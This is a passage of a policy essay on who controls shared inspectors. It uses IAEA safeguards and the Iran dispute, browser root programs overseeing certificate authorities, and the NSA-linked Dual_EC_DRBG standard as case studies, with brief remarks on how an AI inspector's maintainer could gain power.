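The Board then affirmed a wider task for the agency. In 1991 it asked the director general to verify that South Africa's list of nuclear material was complete as well as correct. In 1992 it reaffirmed the agency's right to make sure that all nuclear material was under safeguards, and in 1993 it backed the director general's demand to see additional sites in North Korea. A few states later argued that the 1992 statement didn't count as a decision because it was a chairman's summary of the discussion. Rockwood answers that the Board had used the same form to find Iraq and Romania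 in breach.

In 1995 the Secretariat presented two sets of changes. The most important measure in the first set, which needed no new legal authority, was to assess everything the agency knew about a state together instead of judging each facility separately. The second set gave inspectors access to more information and more places. It needed new authority and became the Additional Protocol, a separate agreement that each state can accept or decline. By June 2025, 144 states had one in force, according to Grossi's *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*. The agency therefore needed a state's consent to enter more places, but it could assess its findings more broadly without that consent.

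The answer to that question soon affected how often inspectors came. If the Secretariat concludes that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, it can reduce routine inspections. In Rockwood's example, a power reactor might get one inspection a year instead of four. If the visits are evenly spaced, a state that diverted fuel just after an inspection would have twelve months instead of three before the next one. The Board took note of this arrangement in 2002, and the Secretariat put it into practice. The Secretariat has used the name State-level concept since 2004, and in 2010 it announced plans to extend the concept to every state.

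### How the concept works

The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) is the fullest official account of the State-level concept. Under the older method, written criteria set the scope and frequency of inspections according to the type of facility and the amount of material. The newer method has more steps, and most of them require judgement.

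| Step | What the Secretariat does | Where it uses judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Generic objectives | Sets the same aims for all states with the same type of agreement, including to detect undeclared material anywhere in a state with a comprehensive one | Hardly at all |
| Path analysis | Works out the routes by which the state could obtain material for a weapon | What the state is technically able to do (the method excludes guesses about its intentions) |
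| Technical objectives | Decides what inspectors must be able to detect along those routes | Which steps on a route matter most |
| State-specific factors | Weighs six features of the state | How well the state cooperates, and which of its capabilities are relevant |
| State-level approach | Writes an internal document that matches inspection measures to the objectives, then a yearly plan | How often and how intensively to inspect, within the limits of the agreement |
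| Evaluation | Reviews the state's declarations, inspection results, open sources and information from third parties | Which information to believe |
| Conclusion | Reports once a year on the state | Whether anything it found is a safeguards concern |

The six factors are (1) the type of agreement and the conclusion the agency has already drawn under it, (2) the state's nuclear industry and related capabilities, (3) the competence of its national system for tracking nuclear material, (4) the agency's ability to use particular measures in the state, (5) the state's cooperation, and (6) the agency's experience with the state.

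Suppose a state has a research reactor but no declared plant for separating plutonium. It could irradiate undeclared uranium in the reactor and separate the plutonium in a hidden laboratory. The technical objectives might then be to detect unrecorded irradiation and signs of such a laboratory. The safeguards agreement doesn't specify how long the state would need to build the laboratory, so the Secretariat's analysts have to estimate it. They may want frequent visits to the reactor if they think it would take months, and accept fewer if they think it would take years.

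The Secretariat had practical reasons for the change. In the five years to 2014, its inspectors took on 14 per cent more nuclear material and 136 more facilities and other locations without a matching increase in resources. The Secretariat wanted to stop "mechanistically carrying out" a list of activities and send inspectors where they would be most useful.

### The dispute of 2012 to 2014

Nobody seriously challenged the concept until 2012, eleven years after the Secretariat first used a tailored approach. Russia then led the objections, although it had supported the earlier reforms and, as a nuclear-weapon state, has no comprehensive agreement itself. At that year's General Conference, Russia and other states asked whether the Secretariat would make political judgements about countries, what terms such as "safeguards-relevant information" covered, and whether the Secretariat needed approval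 from the Board or the Conference to proceed. The Conference asked the director general for a report.

The resulting 11-page document, GOV/2013/38, came out in August 2013. The Secretariat asked the Board only to take note of it. Many members supported it, but others were so hostile that the Board also took note of the director general's promise to produce a fuller version. The General Conference did the same. After six technical meetings with member states, the Secretariat issued the supplementary document, GOV/2014/41, in August 2014. It was more than 60 pages long, and the Secretariat again asked the Board only to take note of it. In September the General Conference adopted by consensus a resolution that stressed the document's assurances and added to them.

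Russia was still not satisfied. Grigory Berdennikov (2014), in *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, called the old system "by nature resistant to political or other extraneous considerations" and said the new one "makes safeguards implementation prone to politicization". He was most worried about information from third parties, which could include false allegations. He said the right to use it was not "a blank check that Member States have given to the Secretariat", and that intelligence services might try to turn the safeguards department "into their branch". He wanted the Secretariat to disclose the origin of any information its inspectors had not gathered themselves, and to defend that information openly before the Board. He also argued that the factors of cooperation and past experience rested on the Secretariat's own opinion, and that almost anything could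 count as a "related" capability.

Rockwood had published her defence shortly before the September meetings. Some critics asked why an Additional Protocol was necessary if the agency could already search for undeclared material. She replied that the right to search came from the original agreement and that the protocol gave the agency better tools for doing so. Others accepted that the agency could follow up signs of undeclared activity but not that it could go looking for them. Rockwood thought this disingenuous, since the agency was unlikely to find such signs without looking. She also accused the critics of wanting to reinterpret the agreements themselves. If their view prevailed, a state such as Iran, with no protocol in force, could stop the agency from investigating signs of undeclared material.

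Rockwood has the better legal argument, given the model's wording and the proposal its negotiators rejected. But that argument doesn't address Berdennikov's main complaint. In the same speech, he accepted that the Secretariat could use all relevant information and assess signs of undeclared activity even in a state without a protocol. He was disputing who controls the use of that authority. Even when an inspector has every right to search, the parties may disagree about how often it should search and whose tips it should trust.

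The objectors won several promises from the Secretariat. It would not add rights or obligations, change "the interpretation of existing rights and obligations", move inspection effort from one group of states to another, or use the concept as a substitute for an Additional Protocol. It would keep political considerations out of the state-specific factors and focus its path analysis on nuclear material, not weapon design. For the immediate future, it would concentrate on updating the 53 tailored approaches already in use.

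The promise about interpretation is weaker than it looks, because the Secretariat believed it had been reading the agreements correctly all along and could keep the promise without changing anything. A clause in the Conference's resolution was more useful in practice because it required the agreement of the state concerned on practical arrangements for new measures in the field. But the clause gave a state no say over how analysts in Vienna evaluated information about that state.

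The critics did not get rules requiring the Secretariat to disclose its sources or the Board to approve each approach, and the agency kept its broader task. In the resolution's preamble, quoted in a reader's comment under Arms Control Law's *Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov* (2014), the Conference again said that the agency should verify the "correctness and completeness" of states' declarations.

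### What the Secretariat concluded about Iran

The argument about third-party information resumed in 2025. In November 2024, the Board had asked the director general, Rafael Grossi, for an assessment of past and present questions about undeclared nuclear material in Iran, "based on all information available". The Secretariat delivered the assessment on 31 May 2025 in the IAEA report *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

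Inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at three places that Iran had not declared. Grossi told the Board that Iran had repeatedly failed to explain them credibly and had tried to clean up the sites. The Secretariat concluded that Iran had run an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s, some of it with undeclared material. It couldn't say whether that material was still outside safeguards, so it couldn't give assurance that Iran's programme was entirely peaceful. But it found "no credible indications" of an ongoing undeclared programme of this kind in 2025. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern and Focus on Pragmatic Diplomacy* called this finding critical.

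The inspectors had reached the sites in 2019 and 2020 under the Additional Protocol, which Iran was applying voluntarily at the time. The investigation therefore depended on that new legal text for access and on the older agreement for Iran's duty to account for all its nuclear material.

The Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran (2025) replied that the main findings came entirely from forged documents supplied by Israel, and it blamed the particles on sabotage. It also objected that the Secretariat had reopened matters the Board closed in 2015, had made some new allegations without showing Iran any evidence, and had no grounds to express concern about uranium enrichment that no agreement forbids.

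These objections affect some conclusions more than others. Inspectors found the particles themselves, so at least that evidence did not come from Israel. The account of a connected programme 20 years earlier drew on a wider range of information, and outsiders can't tell how much of it depends on the disputed documents. As Berdennikov had argued, a state can't properly answer evidence against it that it cannot see. But intelligence services would probably share less if the Secretariat had to name them, and inspectors might then miss real violations. Soldier of the Pen (2025), a blogger who describes himself as a long-standing member of the safeguards department, rejected the charge that it was politicised but conceded that some of Iran's points "ring true".

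### What states did with the conclusions

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Nineteen members voted for the resolution, which the United States, Britain, France and Germany had drafted, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 members abstained and two did not vote, DW reported.

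The Board used Grossi's report selectively, although the UK government (2025) argued that the report "speaks for itself". The Board's resolution, which has the same title as the IAEA's report (2025), listed the Secretariat's unfavourable conclusions but left out the finding that there was no credible sign of a current undeclared programme.

The next day, Grossi told the Board and the UN Security Council that a military operation had begun, according to the IAEA's September report (2025, same title). Israel, later joined by the United States, bombed Iranian nuclear sites during a 12-day war. In *Statement by Permanent Representative of the Russia to the International Organizations*, Ulyanov (2025) said that Western states had used the safeguards system for political and "this time, military objectives". He urged the agency's leaders to work out the consequences of their assessments in advance.

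The vote is very unlikely to have prompted the attack, since a campaign of that size takes far longer than a day to prepare. It may have made the attack easier to justify, but Ulyanov offered no evidence that Israel and the United States would have held back without it. Following his advice would also make the problem worse, because an inspectorate that softened its conclusions to prevent a war would be making the kind of political judgement that Russia objected to in 2012.

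Iran's parliament voted on 25 June 2025 to suspend cooperation with the agency (Scoop, *Nuclear Watchdog Chief Announces Breakthrough On Iran Monitoring*). Iran and the agency agreed in September on a way to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled the deal after the Board passed another critical resolution in November (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). A second war began on 28 February 2026.

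The Secretariat now knows much less about Iran's nuclear material than it did. For 2024 it concluded that the declared material remained in peaceful use. The Board noted in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that the Secretariat could draw no conclusion for 2025 about the declared material it had been unable to verify, including a large amount of highly enriched uranium. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Action by the Council is unlikely because Russia and China can veto it, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

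By mid-November 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. It also had not admitted them to an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared that year, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran says talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it faces military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador said blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect.

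### How much power moved

Most of the shift in power happened between 1991 and 1995, when the IAEA began to search for undeclared activity and to judge each state as a whole. The Board endorsed this, so the Secretariat did not seize power from the states collectively. But inspectors could now ask individual states questions they had not asked before, and countries with good intelligence services could prompt those questions. The State-level concept later gave the Secretariat more discretion over how often to inspect and what to look for.

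This discretion can affect a state's legal position. In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2025) called the verification of highly enriched uranium overdue and cited the 2014 document on its timeliness goals, its targets for how often to check material. By June 2026 Grossi was treating the long delay as a question of compliance with the safeguards agreement. Iran's refusal of access would have been serious under any timetable, but the agency's own working targets helped define how serious it was.

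The Secretariat had influence because the Board relied on its conclusions, which mattered to both sides. That influence was well short of control over the inspected states, because the Secretariat did not gain the power to convict a state, punish it or force its way in. The Board made the finding of non-compliance, other states chose to use force, and Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites for more than a year.

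States could read about the general change in the Board's papers, but they could not see how it affected each country because the tailored approaches are internal documents. The Secretariat consults a state about its own approach, so only the Secretariat is well placed to compare how similar states are treated.

Even published figures don't show whether the agency applies the State-level concept fairly. Iran's mission pointed out that 32 states had safeguards agreements but no Additional Protocol in force in 2024. Iran had 21 of the 100 facilities inspected in this group and received 493 of the 682 inspections, or about 23 per facility, compared with 2.4 in the other states. Iran cited the figures as proof of its cooperation, but they could equally be read as a sign that the agency had singled it out. More likely, Iran was inspected so often because it was enriching uranium close to weapons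 grade, and the agency concentrates on the most sensitive material. To test for bias, an outsider would need to compare Iran with a state that had a similar programme but different allies, and no such state existed.

The procedure also favoured the Secretariat. Taking note of a document neither approves nor rejects it, so the changes could go ahead unless critics won a decision against them. If several parties had to sign each new piece of guidance, its supporters would have to win their agreement instead.

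### Where an AI inspector would differ

An AI inspector would be easier to test for this kind of change than the IAEA, because nobody can ask the inspectorate of 1990 to judge the Iran of 2025. If the parties had kept an old version of the AI inspector, they could run it on a current case and compare its judgment with the new version's. Without that comparison, a reinterpretation introduced by retraining could be harder to notice than the IAEA's, because there might be no document like GOV/2013/38 to argue about.

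A maintainer could also make the change much faster, applying a new reading of a rule to every party overnight. The IAEA took more than a decade to go from its first decisions after Iraq to tailored approaches for a limited group of states, and its critics then had two years of meetings.

The IAEA's conclusions go through a political body, its Board of Governors, before anyone acts on them officially. The Board found Iran non-compliant 12 days after the May 2025 report and took another 15 months to refer it to the Security Council. If an AI inspector's reports triggered penalties automatically, whoever controlled its guidance would have more power than the IAEA Secretariat does.

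An AI inspector that disclosed only violations would also leave out findings in a party's favour. The Secretariat told the Board that it saw no credible sign of a current undeclared programme in Iran. An inspector limited to reporting violations would have sent only the accusations about the past, and Iran could not have cited the favourable finding in its defence.

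## Does the freedom to leave restrain a maintainer? Browsers and certificate authorities

Iran could refuse entry to the IAEA's inspectors, but it couldn't choose a different inspectorate. If parties could easily switch inspectors, they might leave a maintainer that abused its position. We can test this idea on the web, where four American organisations (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) decide which companies may vouch for the identity of websites. Anyone who dislikes their decisions is free to use other software.

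The comparison is loose because the people who make these decisions work for software makers, not for a body set up by treaty, and most of their evidence is public. But they judge whether others keep agreed rules, can change those rules, and can ruin a company by ruling against it.

### Why one browser can ruin an authority

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser has to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site sends a certificate, a file that ties the site's name to a public key. A certificate authority, usually a company, has checked that whoever asked for the certificate controls that name, and has signed the file. The browser follows the signatures, often through an intermediate certificate, to a root certificate it already holds. These roots make up the browser's root store, and the team that chooses them is called a root program. If the signatures don't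 lead to a root in the store, the user sees a full-page warning instead of the site.

Authorities need strict supervision because a single dishonest or careless one can vouch for an impostor of almost any site in the world.

A certificate authority can lose its customers even if some browsers still accept it. Suppose a browser used by 5 per cent of an online shop's visitors stops accepting the shop's authority. The shop can keep its certificate and scare away those visitors, or it can get a certificate from another authority, perhaps for free. Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava, in *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet*, sampled certificates in January 2023 and found that 61 per cent came from Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues them free and automatically. Almost any shop would switch, even though its old certificate still worked for 95 per cent of its visitors.

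There are also few root stores to choose from. *Tracing Your Roots* (Ma, Austgen and colleagues, 2021) identified the stores behind 77 per cent of the 200 browsers and other programs that most often contacted a large content network. Hundreds of products relied on about a dozen stores, and nearly all of those stores derived from three root programs, run by Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla. Android and the main versions of Linux copied Mozilla's store, sometimes almost two years late. Google launched a fourth program, for Chrome, in 2022. In 2023 the platforms of Apple, Google and Microsoft accounted for 89 per cent of browser use on phones and 90 per cent on desktop computers, according to Grindal and colleagues.

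### A vote that failed and a rule that took effect anyway

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary association, writes the common rules for certificate authorities. In 2023 its voting members were 55 authorities and 11 makers of browsers and similar software. A proposal needs two thirds of the authorities' votes and more than half of the browser makers' votes, so just over a third of the authorities that vote can block any proposal.

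They used this power in 2019, when Google proposed cutting the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 825 days to about 13 months. A certificate records what was true when the authority issued it, so if a site changes hands, its previous owner may still hold a certificate that browsers accept. A shorter lifetime limits how long that lasts. All seven browser makers that voted were in favour, but the authorities voted 20 to 11 against, with two abstaining, according to CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019). An earlier attempt had failed in 2017, according to Helme's *Ballot SC22 Reduce Certificate Lifetimes*.

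The authorities had reasons besides their own convenience. Bailey (2019), in *Ballot SC22*, explained that Entrust had voted against shorter certificate lifetimes because the security problems were hypothetical and nobody had fully analysed the benefits. He also cited a poll by DigiCert, another large authority, in which 81 per cent of the customers who replied opposed the change. Seventy per cent had no automatic way to replace certificates, so shorter lifetimes meant more manual work.

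Apple then imposed the limit alone. In February 2020 it told a meeting of the Forum that Safari would reject any certificate issued from 1 September that was valid for more than 398 days, as Entrust's *Apple Announces 398 Day Maximum Certificate Lifetime* (2020) reported. Mozilla and Google followed. The Forum's rules still allowed longer certificates, but hardly any public website could use one that iPhones rejected. By defeating the earlier proposal, which would have taken effect in April 2020, the authorities delayed the change by five months.

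Authorities also had to work out what the new limit meant for them. In *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates*, Santoni (2020) wrote to Apple on behalf of one authority, which understood that Apple would not only reject longer certificates but also treat them as violations of its root policy. He said nobody could infer this from Apple's published announcement, and asked Apple to clarify it publicly. The distinction matters to an authority because a policy violation can count against its place in the store, while a rejected certificate inconveniences one customer.

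In April 2025 the Forum voted on a much deeper cut, proposed by Apple. The maximum certificate lifetime fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029, according to *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025). This time 25 authorities and all four browser makers that voted were in favour, five authorities abstained and no one voted against, according to CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). At least six authorities that had opposed a 13-month limit in 2019, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, now supported the 47-day limit.

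The spread of automatic renewal probably explains part of this. But a no vote had also lost most of its value, since the authorities had seen Apple enforce what the Forum had rejected. If they had voted down the 47-day limit, the browser makers could have put it in their own policies, perhaps with less than the four years' notice the ballot gave.

This makes the Forum's voting record hard to interpret. Grindal and colleagues count 156 ballots since 2013 that both browser makers and certificate authorities supported, and only four that browser makers supported and authorities opposed. They take the near-unanimity as a sign that the Forum can reconcile the two sides. But the authorities' votes are weaker evidence of consent if they vote for rules they expect to face anyway.

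### What Google keeps for itself

Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires certificate authorities to follow the Forum's rules, acknowledges that no single organisation, including Google, can grant exceptions to them, and adds stricter rules of its own. Google includes or removes roots "as it deems appropriate at its sole discretion", according to its *Apply for Inclusion*. A root's value to Chrome's users must exceed its risk, and Google judges whether it does. Google therefore holds the residual rights, in Grossman and Hart's sense, over who may vouch for a website in Chrome. New versions of the root store reach users automatically about every three months, according to Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

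The main requirements that the policy is phasing in leave Google some further choices:

| Requirement | When it applies | What Google can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| No more than two roots per owner | From 15 September 2027 | Whether to keep extra roots for a time |
| No roots with keys more than 15 years old | In stages from April 2026 | Whether to keep an old root while its replacement is pending |
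| Roots that serve websites only, not email or software signing | From 15 June 2026 for existing roots | Whether to give a temporary reprieve to an owner that applied for a replacement in time |
| Automatic issue and renewal of certificates | From 15 March 2027 | How often an authority must renew its test certificates, beyond once every 30 days |

Google consults the authorities. It first wanted to limit roots to seven years, but extended this to 15 after hearing from them and studying how widely devices recognised each root, according to Google's *Moving Forward, Together* (2026). But the authorities have no veto. After an earlier revision in February 2025, Google asked every authority in the store to confirm that it would comply, and all of them did, according to Google's *CABF F2F 64 Chrome Browser Update* (2025).

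Large authorities can adapt. DigiCert (2026) chose two roots to keep and planned to start issuing certificates from them by default on 12 November 2026, ten months before the deadline. It had postponed the switch once, from October. Most customers would not have to do anything, but those who had built older roots into their own devices or software would have to change them.

A small authority may decide that compliance isn't worth the trouble. On 10 July 2026, Google told Firmaprofesional, a Spanish authority, that its root broke the rule that a root must serve only websites. Firmaprofesional (2026) found seven offending certificates beneath the root. They were for tasks such as time-stamping documents and smart-card login, and none had issued a website certificate. Google announced that Chrome would reject new certificates under the root after 30 September. Firmaprofesional decided not to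 ask for an exemption or a replacement, and by the end of August it was issuing all its public website certificates through DigiCert. Izenpe, another Spanish authority, had also moved to an outside provider after Google began phasing out its root.

Firmaprofesional had ample warning, since Google sent it drafts of the policy in 2024 and 2025 and asked for comments. It replied to neither. Still, a rule meant to simplify the store has made a European authority a customer of an American one, though no one has shown that Firmaprofesional wrongly vouched for any website.

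### How Google removes an authority

The first big removal was of Symantec, then the largest certificate authority. In September 2015, Google discovered that Thawte, one of Symantec's brands, had issued a certificate for google.com while testing its systems. Google later claimed that Symantec had improperly issued more than 30,000 certificates over the years, while Symantec admitted to 127. In July 2017, unsatisfied with Symantec's improvements, Google published a plan to stop trusting the company's certificates, so it was judging a case in which it was also the injured party. Symantec had issued more than 30 per cent of all valid certificates in 2015, so Google withdrew trust gradually, over several versions of Chrome.

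In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, citing years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve. The cutoff took effect that November, and Entrust later sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, a competitor. People in the industry had publicly debated Entrust's record before the decision. Unmitigated Risk's *Why We Trust WebPKI Root Certificate Authorities*, written during that debate, compares root programs to the justices of a supreme court, who interpret general standards and give their reasons openly. The comparison is somewhat generous, because root programs write the rules they apply and belong to companies with a stake in the outcome, which isn't usually true of judges.

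On 30 May 2025, Google announced that Chrome would also reject certificates that Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary issued after 31 July. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) gave much the same reasons as for Entrust, including "a pattern of compliance failures" and a lack of measurable progress after publicly reported incidents. Certificates the two companies had already issued would keep working until they expired, and employers could still trust the companies' roots on their own computers. Google warned in a notice to the authorities, *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025), that further breaches before the cutoff could bring the removal forward.

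A customer that renewed its certificate just before the July cutoff could have kept it for up to 398 days, but from March 2029 the limit will be 47. These shorter lifetimes, which the authorities approved, will make any future removal take effect much faster.

Chunghwa Telecom kept its seat in the CA/Browser Forum and could still vote on the rules for certificates, although Chrome no longer accepted its new certificates by default. The Forum's *Ballot SC102* (2026) lists it among the 19 certificate authorities that approved a rule change in July 2026.

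### Is the web safer for it?

The case for the present system begins with DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. In July 2011 an Iranian hacker broke into it and forged certificates for many large websites. The major browser makers removed DigiNotar within days of one another. The Forum then adopted its first general rules for website certificates, and Google proposed the public transparency logs that now let site owners find wrongly issued certificates.

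Security improved a great deal after that. Grindal and colleagues cite a study that found errors in more than 12 per cent of the certificates issued in 2012 but in only 0.02 per cent of those issued in 2017. Firefox loaded 27 per cent of web pages over encrypted connections in October 2013 and 79 per cent in July 2023, though free certificates and public alarm about government surveillance explain some of that growth. The fall in errors is good evidence for common rules backed by a threat of removal. It is much weaker evidence that browser makers need to overrule the Forum, because it came before Apple's 2020 limit and most of the removals described here.

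The public record of incidents restrains everyone involved, including Google. Authorities must report their failures on a public website, where competitors and researchers can question them. When Google wrongly described two of Firmaprofesional's seven certificates, Firmaprofesional pointed out the mistake and Google accepted the correction. If Google removed one authority for faults it forgave in another, outsiders could compare the reports. But they could not see how Google weighed each authority's value against its risk, which is the part of the decision Google could most easily skew.

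Google competes with some of the certificate authorities it judges, because it runs one itself, Google Trust Services. Grindal and colleagues list that authority among the suppliers on which the web company Cloudflare relies, yet they are not very worried about bias. They argue that browser makers have no place in the certificate market and gain nothing by excluding an authority unfairly. None of this suggests that Google removed Symantec, Entrust or the others to win customers, and the complaints against them were detailed and public. A shared AI inspector would need a clearer separation between its maintainer and the parties it inspects.

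### States below companies

In the early 1990s, many lawyers and engineers expected governments to run the certificate system. *The Emergence of Public Key Infrastructures* (Mueller, 2026) describes a 1994 American proposal for every country to have a national authority at the top. Governments would recognise one another's authorities directly or rely on a global root, perhaps under a United Nations agency. A 1995 Utah law gave a state agency the job. But online shops needed certificates immediately, and by the time governments had drafted their plans, browser makers were already shipping lists of trusted roots.

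To measure how far the web had departed from national borders, Mueller used a server in Beijing in late 2025 to collect certificates from websites under China's .cn domain. Foreign certificate authorities, especially American ones, had issued a dominant share of them, even though China insists on sovereignty over its internet. He concludes that states take part in a global order they do not rule.

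The US government could still influence the system, because American organisations run all four root programs. A court order or sanctions could bind them, much as subpoenas reached the records that SWIFT kept in Virginia. Other governments have less influence. When Google told website owners which names to look for on certificates affected by the 2025 removals, the list included Taiwan's cabinet, the Executive Yuan.

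The European Union has tried to limit this discretion by law. Article 45 of its eIDAS regulation on electronic identity, as amended in 2024, requires browser makers to recognise "qualified" website certificates, which are issued by authorities that member states supervise. A browser maker may take precautions if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach, but it must notify the European Commission and the national supervisor. If the supervisor investigates and lets the authority keep its status, it asks the browser maker to lift the precautions.

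Unlike Google's policy, the law provides a public body that can disagree with Google about an authority. But a government might protect an authority that deserves removal, or one that it uses for spying. DigiNotar was in a member state, and its users were safer because browser makers could drop it within days. The emergency exception would still allow a quick response to such a break-in, but it fits less well when the evidence is a long series of small failures, as with Entrust and Netlock. So far, the law has not freed European certificates from Google's technical rules. DigiCert is applying its latest changes for Chrome to the EU's qualified certificates as well as to all its others.

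### Who can leave

| Who | Way out | Cost | Pressure on a browser maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Install another browser | Low on a computer, but on iPhones Apple does not let Chrome use its own root store | Strong if many sites stop working |
| Websites | Change to another authority | Often nothing | Almost none, since a site can't choose its visitors' browsers |
| Authorities | Serve customers that don't need browsers, such as machines that identify themselves to one another | Most of the public web business | Little, unless the authority is very large |
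| States | Promote a national browser, make people install a root, or pass a law | High, and sometimes a loss of security | Depends on the size of the market |

Users can leave most easily, but they rarely have a reason to, because websites usually replace a removed authority's certificates before visitors notice. Users would leave if a browser suddenly blocked many of the sites they wanted, which is why Google removed Symantec slowly. Let's Encrypt, which issued 61 per cent of the certificates in the 2023 sample, would be even harder to remove. Users' freedom to leave therefore protects large authorities from hasty removal but does almost nothing for a small one that Google treats unfairly. Grindal and colleagues point out that browser makers can weaken even this restraint by acting together, because users who switch browsers will then see the same warning.

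States can go further than certificate authorities in escaping browser makers' control, but not always to their citizens' benefit. Kazakhstan's government, for example, used its control of the national telecoms company to make people install a root certificate that let it spy on their communications. This illustrates why many users would rather trust Google than their own government.

The root programs check one another when one is too lenient. Microsoft has accepted government-run authorities that Mozilla refused, but a website that wants to reach everyone can't rely on those authorities. No program can correct another's excessive strictness, because none can make a rival's browser accept a root. If each of four programs independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly removing an authority, the chance that at least one does so is about 19 per cent, and one removal may be enough to ruin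 the authority. If the authority is dangerous and each program independently has an even chance of overlooking this, the chance that all four do is about 6 per cent. Rules work the same way. When Apple allowed certificates to last 398 days and the Forum allowed 825, authorities had to keep to 398.

In practice the programs are not independent, since Mozilla and Google copied Apple's limit and everyone dropped DigiNotar. They also don't always agree. Chrome's removal of Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock did not apply on iPhones because of Apple's restriction. Some Linux systems accidentally began trusting Symantec's roots again because their copied stores could not record Mozilla's partial distrust. These gaps did little to help the removed authorities, whose customers still needed to reach people using Chrome on other devices.

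Several competing AI inspectors would face the same problem. The strictest would set the rule if a party needed a clean report from all of them, and the most lenient would if the party could choose any one. The second case was Weil's objection to letting AI developers hire their own verifiers. Requiring clean reports from three inspectors out of four would avoid both extremes, but every party would have to accept a verdict even when its preferred inspector rejected it. Browser makers have not agreed to such a rule. Grindal and colleagues say they keep separate root stores because each wants to control the risks in its own products. Rival states would have an even stronger reason to insist on that control. A state that switched inspectors would also have to persuade its rivals to believe the new one's reports.

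## Is capture of a standards body noticed? The Dual_EC_DRBG standard

Noticing that a maintainer has corrupted a shared inspector may not protect the parties that can't leave it. In the case of a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, people noticed early, but it made little difference. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects American secrets, supplied the design. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency whose cryptographic standards companies use worldwide, approved it in June 2006, although researchers had already warned that it could hide a secret key. NIST withdrew it in April 2014, seven months after newspapers reported on leaked NSA documents.

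Dual EC was one of four generators in the standard, so nobody had to use it, whereas every party would have to accept an update to a shared inspector. But the standard's approvers, much like those of an inspector update, had to judge a technical design that came from the member who understood it best.

### A generator with a hidden key

Encryption protects a message only if nobody can guess the key. A computer gathers a little true randomness from physical processes, and a pseudorandom number generator expands it into as many numbers as the computer needs. The generator updates a secret internal state as it runs, and anyone who learns that state can calculate every later number. A web server sends some of these numbers openly and makes keys from others, so the numbers it sends openly must not reveal the state.

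Dual EC uses two fixed public points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together. Adding *s* copies of *P* gives *sP*, which is easy to compute, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover *s* from *sP*. When the generator's state is *s*, it takes its output from the horizontal coordinate of *sQ* and its next state from the horizontal coordinate of *sP*.

The weakness is that some number *d* always links the two points:

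*P* = *dQ*

Adding *Q* to itself *d* times gives *P*. Whoever creates the points can choose *d* first and calculate one point from the other, but no one else can feasibly find *d* from the points. Multiplying the output point *sQ* by *d* gives *sP*, and therefore the next state. The generator drops 16 of the 256 bits before releasing its output, but a computer can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities. Someone who knows *d* and sees 30 bytes of output can then predict later output.

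The real *d* has never become public. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) describes how the three and other researchers tested the attack by putting their own points into four widely used software libraries. With 16 processors, they needed at most three seconds to break a connection that used one version of RSA Security's BSAFE library, and about an hour for another version.

### How three bodies approved one text

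The NSA first took Dual EC to a committee of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), where membership fees kept most academics away. In 2003 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) already had a draft standard for random numbers that did not include Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted had approved it. The United States objected to the whole draft and supplied a 153-page replacement based on ANSI's text, which included the NSA's elliptic-curve points. ISO published a standard containing Dual EC in November 2005, according to Ashur and Luykx's *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*.

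NIST wrote its own version, Special Publication 800-90 (later 800-90A), alongside ANSI's, with essentially the same text. It published a draft in December 2005 and gave the public six and a half weeks to comment. The draft did not mention that Dual EC came from the NSA.

By then several people had seen the problem, as this table shows. It draws on the emails and patent records that Bernstein and colleagues collected.

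| When | Who | What they raised | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2004 | John Kelsey of NIST | Where *Q* came from | Don Johnson of Entrust, who had presented the design, replied that the NSA had quashed the idea of generating *Q* in a standard way and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly |
| January 2005 | Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, a Canadian company | The trapdoor and ways to avoid it, in a patent application | They apparently did not tell ANSI's committee, though both took part in its discussions |
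| 2005 | Niels Ferguson of Microsoft | The trapdoor, in a report to ANSI | ANSI and NIST added an optional method for making new points |
| March and May 2006 | Kristian Gjøsteen, then Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko | A bias in the output, which a random number generator should not have | NIST left the design unchanged |
| August 2007 | Dan Shumow and Ferguson | The trapdoor, in a short talk at a major cryptography conference | NIST replied to a critical article that it had no evidence that anyone held the secret number |

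### Why the warnings failed

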